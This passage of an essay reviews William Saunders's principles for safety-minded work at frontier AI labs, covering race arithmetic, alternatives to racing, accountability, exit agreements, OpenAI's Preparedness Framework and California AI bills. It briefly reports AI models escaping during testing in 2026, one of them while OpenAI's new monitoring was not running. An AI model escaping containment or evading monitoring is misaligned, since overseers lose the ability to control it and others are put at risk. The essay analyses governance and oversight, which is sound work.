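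without racing: 0.5*r* + 0.5(*r* + *d*) = *r* + 0.5*d*

with racing: 0.7*r* + 0.3(*r* + *d*) + 5 = *r* + 0.3*d* + 5

Racing is the safer choice only if 0.2*d* is more than 5, which means your rival's victory has to be over 25 percentage points riskier than yours. The gap between 8 and 50 per cent in the LessWrong commenter's example would be enough, but a modest difference in carefulness between two American companies probably wouldn't.

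The result depends heavily on how the rival reacts. If Bob speeds up as well, and your chance of winning rises only to 55 per cent, *d* would have to be more than 100 points for racing to be worthwhile, which is impossible however bad Bob is.

Saunders thinks some Western labs would be more responsible winners than others, but he is unsure how big the difference is and thinks it could change. He says he is afraid of an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of both sides escalating, depending more on AI and cutting corners on safety, so the 5 in the formula worries him more than *d*.

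Amodei argues for staying in the race because stopping would give up AI's great benefits and could let authoritarian states build it first. He also thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can lower it for everyone by influencing the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Anthropic has more influence if it leads, though he concedes that leading also accelerates the field.

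RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this position. Say things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds AI quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. If Anthropic stays in and has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 per cent

against 60 if it stops. Anthropic's presence is therefore worth six points, but only if it does less than six points of damage by making everyone go faster. RogerDearnaley's numbers leave that damage out, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

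In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trade is worthwhile. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and points out that Amodei himself says a company can influence others from second place. That seems right to me, for follower companies as well as leaders, and it weakens the argument for being first much more than the argument for taking part.

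### Principle 6: alternatives to racing

Saunders wants people to try diplomacy even if they expect it to fail. It is certain to fail if they never negotiate, and talking has few downsides compared with racing. He also suggests several other alternatives to racing.

One option Saunders gives is to attract the rival's scientists. The United States built the bomb largely because the people able to do it preferred America to Germany. He says it could perhaps have hired them all and not built the bomb. He thinks the US should speed up immigration for AI researchers from China, which he calls cheap and valuable. This would slow China, but it would also speed up the US if the researchers joined American frontier labs.

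Companies could also compete on safety and reliability, so that the rewards go to work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

The most drastic alternative is sabotage. Saunders cites the wartime operations against heavy water production in occupied Norway, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He wouldn't condone sabotaging AI projects today, and would consider it only if a government did it and some party was behaving recklessly. Even then, he says only that it might be better than a dangerous race towards military AI or poorly understood AGI. But the saboteur decides who is reckless, and China could judge American labs reckless because of the escaped agents of 2026.

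A LessWrong reader asked why Saunders hadn't considered the risk of weaponisation. The reader thought that every government with a big military will invest in AI weapons and that no international law could prevent it. Saunders does mention military AI, but none of his principles deals with it, and it makes most of them harder to follow. A defence ministry that sees AI as a weapon will fear losing the race more, share less about its progress, and won't stop just because a company wants to. But the reader also said that such weapons are hard to conceal, which would make an agreement to limit them easier to check.

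By July 2026 many people inside the labs wanted an alternative. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that increasingly agreed a slowdown might be needed but could not risk slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that going slower would give "much-needed time", but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

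The statement is a reasonable start on Principle 6. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for preparations and not for a slower pace now, which let people with quite different views sign it. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the statement played down the danger. Signing required little of the companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had gone further and endorsed a slower pace of development.

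Governments have made a smaller start through diplomacy. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, as Condon reported, and Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. But China has called the American appeals for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to chips. Whatever the merits of those controls, Beijing might understandably doubt an offer to slow down together while they remain in place.

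### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It will delay further if it isn't satisfied by then.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This is close to the shift of effort that Saunders describes under Principle 3. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier moved roughly 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That move is less close to what Saunders describes, because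 he would have kept people working on products.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. But he expects continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much lower figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, would have a larger effect if the company kept it up as AI research became automated. The group expects it would postpone full automation by about two weeks.

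The delay partly meets Principle 3 because it includes a real shift of staff and a condition for extending it, but it hardly slows the race. The extra weeks may still be worthwhile for security, since thieves could give a stolen model to a rival immediately.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, which would show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This plan follows Principle 6 more closely than anything the labs have done. It would sacrifice more than Saunders says diplomacy does, because a pause uses up the American lead while the talks go on, and it depends on knowing accurately how much lead is left.

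Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have recently finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead.

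## Accountability, and when to leave

Jacob Young, who is confident that somebody would blow the whistle, assumes that people inside a company know what is going on and can safely talk about it. When Saunders left OpenAI, departing staff risked losing a lot of money if they talked. Saunders's last two principles are about keeping some control over what you help to build and what to do once you have lost that control.

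### Principle 7: accountability

Principle 7 is not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account. Saunders's example is the letter that Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The two physicists could briefly influence whether the United States took the idea seriously, but by the end they had no say in how it used the bomb. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

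Szilárd tried to regain some influence with his petition of July 1945. The signers wanted President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and let it accept or refuse them, before using atomic weapons. Truman never saw the petition. Saunders writes that it went to James F. Byrnes, who was supposed to give it to the president. In the usual history, Szilárd had taken an earlier appeal to Byrnes that spring, and the July petition went up through the army, which held on to it. Either way, the scientists relied on the goodwill of people who wanted to use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

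Saunders admits that Szilárd and Einstein might not have been able to keep the idea secret. But he thinks an idea alone doesn't start a huge industrial project, because somebody has to persuade a government that it can and should be done. That is fair, but the American effort stayed small for about two years after the letter, and a British report in 1941 did much to change that. The two men may therefore have had less power to give away than the story suggests.

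It is also an odd example of unaccountable power, because Roosevelt and Truman answered to voters, which the head of an AI company does not. But voters couldn't judge a decision about a weapon they had never heard of. An official or executive is accountable for a decision only if the people who could remove them know about it.

Researchers benefit from asking for conditions early, because they have the most bargaining power before joining a company and very little once the system works. Posting as William_S, Saunders said he would ask any future employer about its exit agreements before joining, because a company that has just made an offer wants the candidate to accept.

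### Principle 8: noticing, and leaving

Principle 8 is to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles. Saunders lists five warning signs:

- People are keeping you in the dark about important information.
- People are isolating you from power.
- You see bad decisions that nobody corrects.
- You don't trust those in charge to behave responsibly, and see no way to hold them accountable.
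- You don't see anyone seriously considering plausible alternatives.

Most of these concern your own position in the organisation, so you can check them without forecasting when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. The first is the hardest to spot, because people often don't know what information is being withheld from them.

Saunders finds it difficult to say what to do next, but thinks the safest default is "to just leave". In the comments, he qualified this by saying that the decision also depends on whether you have better alternatives and how much power you really have. He doesn't blame someone who thinks it through and concludes that something is wrong but that they can't do anything about it, though he thinks they should still look for ways to push in the right direction. For example, someone at a lab could decide roughly what chance of success a campaign for a pause would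 need before they would quit and endorse it.

The qualification is sensible, but it makes staying much easier to justify. Almost anyone can believe that they have a little influence and that their replacement would be worse. A threshold for quitting helps only if you set it before you reach it, and it helps more if you tell somebody else what it is.

Leaving also harms the organisation, because if everyone with scruples leaves, people without them make the decisions. Saunders reports that many or all of the people who argued against releasing OpenAI's most dangerous systems have since left the company.

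A resignation can still have an effect outside the company. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left in September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thought AI companies weren't acting responsibly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention, which increased further when AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed, and wrote that "Jacob is correct here" (Fortune, 2026). Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so they seem to have agreed about much of the danger and disagreed about whether to stay. Hubinger's support probably made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss, and he could give that support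 only because he still worked at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Saunders started thinking about the principles when OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework. The draft framework graded AI systems in four areas, with "Critical" as the most severe level.

| Area | The danger at the Critical level |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A system that can find and exploit flaws in all software could let one attacker cause a catastrophe. |
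| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | A new biological agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions. |
| Persuasion | People could use a superhuman persuader to control nation states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy. |
| Autonomy | A model that does AI research by itself could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. |

Saunders thought much of this was useful, but he was disturbed that the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one.

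A Critical system might be the best defence against a worse system that someone else had already released, and under Saunders's own safety-benefits analysis, that would count in its favour. But he understood the executive to be asking whether OpenAI should impose a risk on the world whenever OpenAI thought it right, and neither of his first two principles allows that.

Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release High or Critical systems unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and he gives it some credit. But he remained uneasy that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, since the internal Safety Advisory Group could only advise.

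The framework OpenAI published in December 2023 gave the board of directors the right to reverse the leadership's decisions. Events in November had shown that such a right might have little effect. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Saunders lost trust both in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of OpenAI's leaders.

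Saunders later advised people to assume that a company's directors "were basically selected by the CEO" unless there is evidence to the contrary. There is some such evidence at Anthropic, where a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Under Principle 7, this is better than a board the chief executive picks. But OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman and still lost once the staff took his side. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's directors would do better in the same position. Saunders also thought that Anthropic's employees should be able to take concerns about Amodei to a director other than him or his sister Daniela.

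OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, the company doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Persuasion was one of the four areas in the draft that Saunders saw, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, points out that the new version didn't yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds.

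The advisory group still only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the situation had really changed, and to say publicly that it was making an adjustment. The first promise is close to Principle 4, but the clause still allows OpenAI to relax its own rules because a rival was careless.

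The executive's question became real in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, it could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

The release doesn't necessarily break the commitment that Saunders and his colleagues won, which allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous system once it had reduced the risk. The commitment's weak point is that it depends on judging correctly whether the risk is low enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on a model that escaped during testing that summer, because it had underestimated what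 the model could do. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for its most capable training runs and for Astra when it uses tools, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. That is a substantial amount of computing to devote to safety, but the company had underestimated one model shortly before it had to assess a more dangerous one.

OpenAI said in August that the framework no longer fits its systems and that it would write a new one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The first published framework made that team responsible for running the evaluations and reporting to the advisory group. Saunders had worried about the team in 2024, when its head was removed in circumstances he found unclear.

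### The exit agreements

Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, under which departing employees stood to lose vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company. He says OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff, refused to negotiate, and downplayed the matter when the story came out.

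The agreements also undermined the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could fire a member of the Safety Advisory Group who objected to a release, then press that person to sign an agreement not to discuss the release with the public or the government. The group's advice would then have been non-binding, and secret in the most important cases.

Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. The threat of losing equity could still silence people, even if OpenAI never carried it out. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from them. Saunders acknowledges these steps but points out that OpenAI took them only under heavy pressure from inside and outside the company.

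He doesn't think every such contract is malicious. If a company fires someone for good reasons, it may be fair to offer them money not to complain about it. But the contract could be much narrower, letting the person disclose that they signed it and criticise the company's later conduct. OpenAI's version was unusually bad because it threatened property that employees believed they already owned, and because so much money was at stake. Saunders thought Anthropic should improve its own agreements too, though he wasn't sure how many of the same faults they had.

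### SB 1047 and the outside check

When Saunders wrote the essay, he knew of no law that would stop a company from releasing a Critical system. He thought SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, was the best attempt he had seen to change that. It would have let companies make their own decisions but required them to provide information about their risk assessments and safety measures. It would also have protected whistleblowers who raised concerns about critical harms, even if no harm had yet occurred and nobody had broken an existing law.

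An earlier version of the bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division. Saunders hoped it would recruit people who understood the technology and could represent the public in high-risk decisions. It would only have advised the state's attorney general, with no power to impose fines.

Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove the division. It argued that the mandate was too vague, and that the division might harm startups and independent developers, depending on its "opinions or political agenda". Saunders accepted that the division could have turned out badly, but thought a responsible policy team would have tried to improve or replace it. He thought Anthropic could have asked for smaller fines if it feared misguided enforcement, and that it acted against Principle 1 by getting rid of the division instead.

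Under Principle 2, Saunders objected to Anthropic's position on liability. Anthropic preferred to hold companies responsible after a disaster, and wrote that sceptics could then choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". Saunders replied that they would be putting other people in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from somebody who miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who are sure they are safe.

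Liability also has a limit that Saunders doesn't mention. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so even a company that calculates the risk correctly has too little reason to be careful. Courts can't compensate anyone after human extinction. But vague powers can also do harm, and Anthropic's worry about the division was more reasonable than its confidence in lawsuits.

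Saunders gave Anthropic some credit for reconsidering the bill after the amendments and concluding that it "presents a feasible compliance burden". The final text still allowed the state to act before any harm occurred if there was an imminent threat to public safety. He was much harsher on OpenAI, which warned of bad consequences without naming specific faults in the bill and wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, where no similar legislation was under way. If OpenAI had been acting in good faith, he wrote, it could have proposed that the California law expire once a similar federal law existed.

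Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. That covers much of what Saunders called the most important ingredients of SB 1047. But the law created nothing like the Frontier Model Division, so the public still has no expert body of its own to review a risky model before its release.

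### What Saunders did next

In June 2024 Saunders signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of frontier companies. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once an adequate anonymous route existed, use it before going public.

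In his Senate testimony dated 17 September, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

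Saunders asked Congress to give insiders a clear point of contact and legal protection, and to require outside testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. He also supported the independent oversight body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, which would come closer to Principle 1 than anything in SB 53. Only an insider could have told the public about most of the security problems he described, which is a good argument for the letter's demands.

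In the essay, Saunders warned that if all the talent went to the labs, nobody else would be able to assess what they were doing. He next intended to help build that ability in government or civil society, "instead of just joining another lab and hoping for the best". He then worked at the evaluator METR, which fits this plan well. METR's staff page for him now lists him as a former member.

Saunders very probably works at Anthropic now. A William Saunders signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, named William Saunders among the people at Anthropic who had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Barnes listed the names from memory and expected about two mistakes, but is unlikely to have confused a former colleague with someone else. Neither source gives a reason for the move.

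Barnes drew up the list to show how many more experienced safety researchers Anthropic had than METR, the concentration of talent Saunders had warned about. The move also took Saunders to a company he had accused of acting against two of his principles. This doesn't necessarily contradict his later view that working at a lab can be defensible for someone who keeps track of what is wrong there and what would make them quit.
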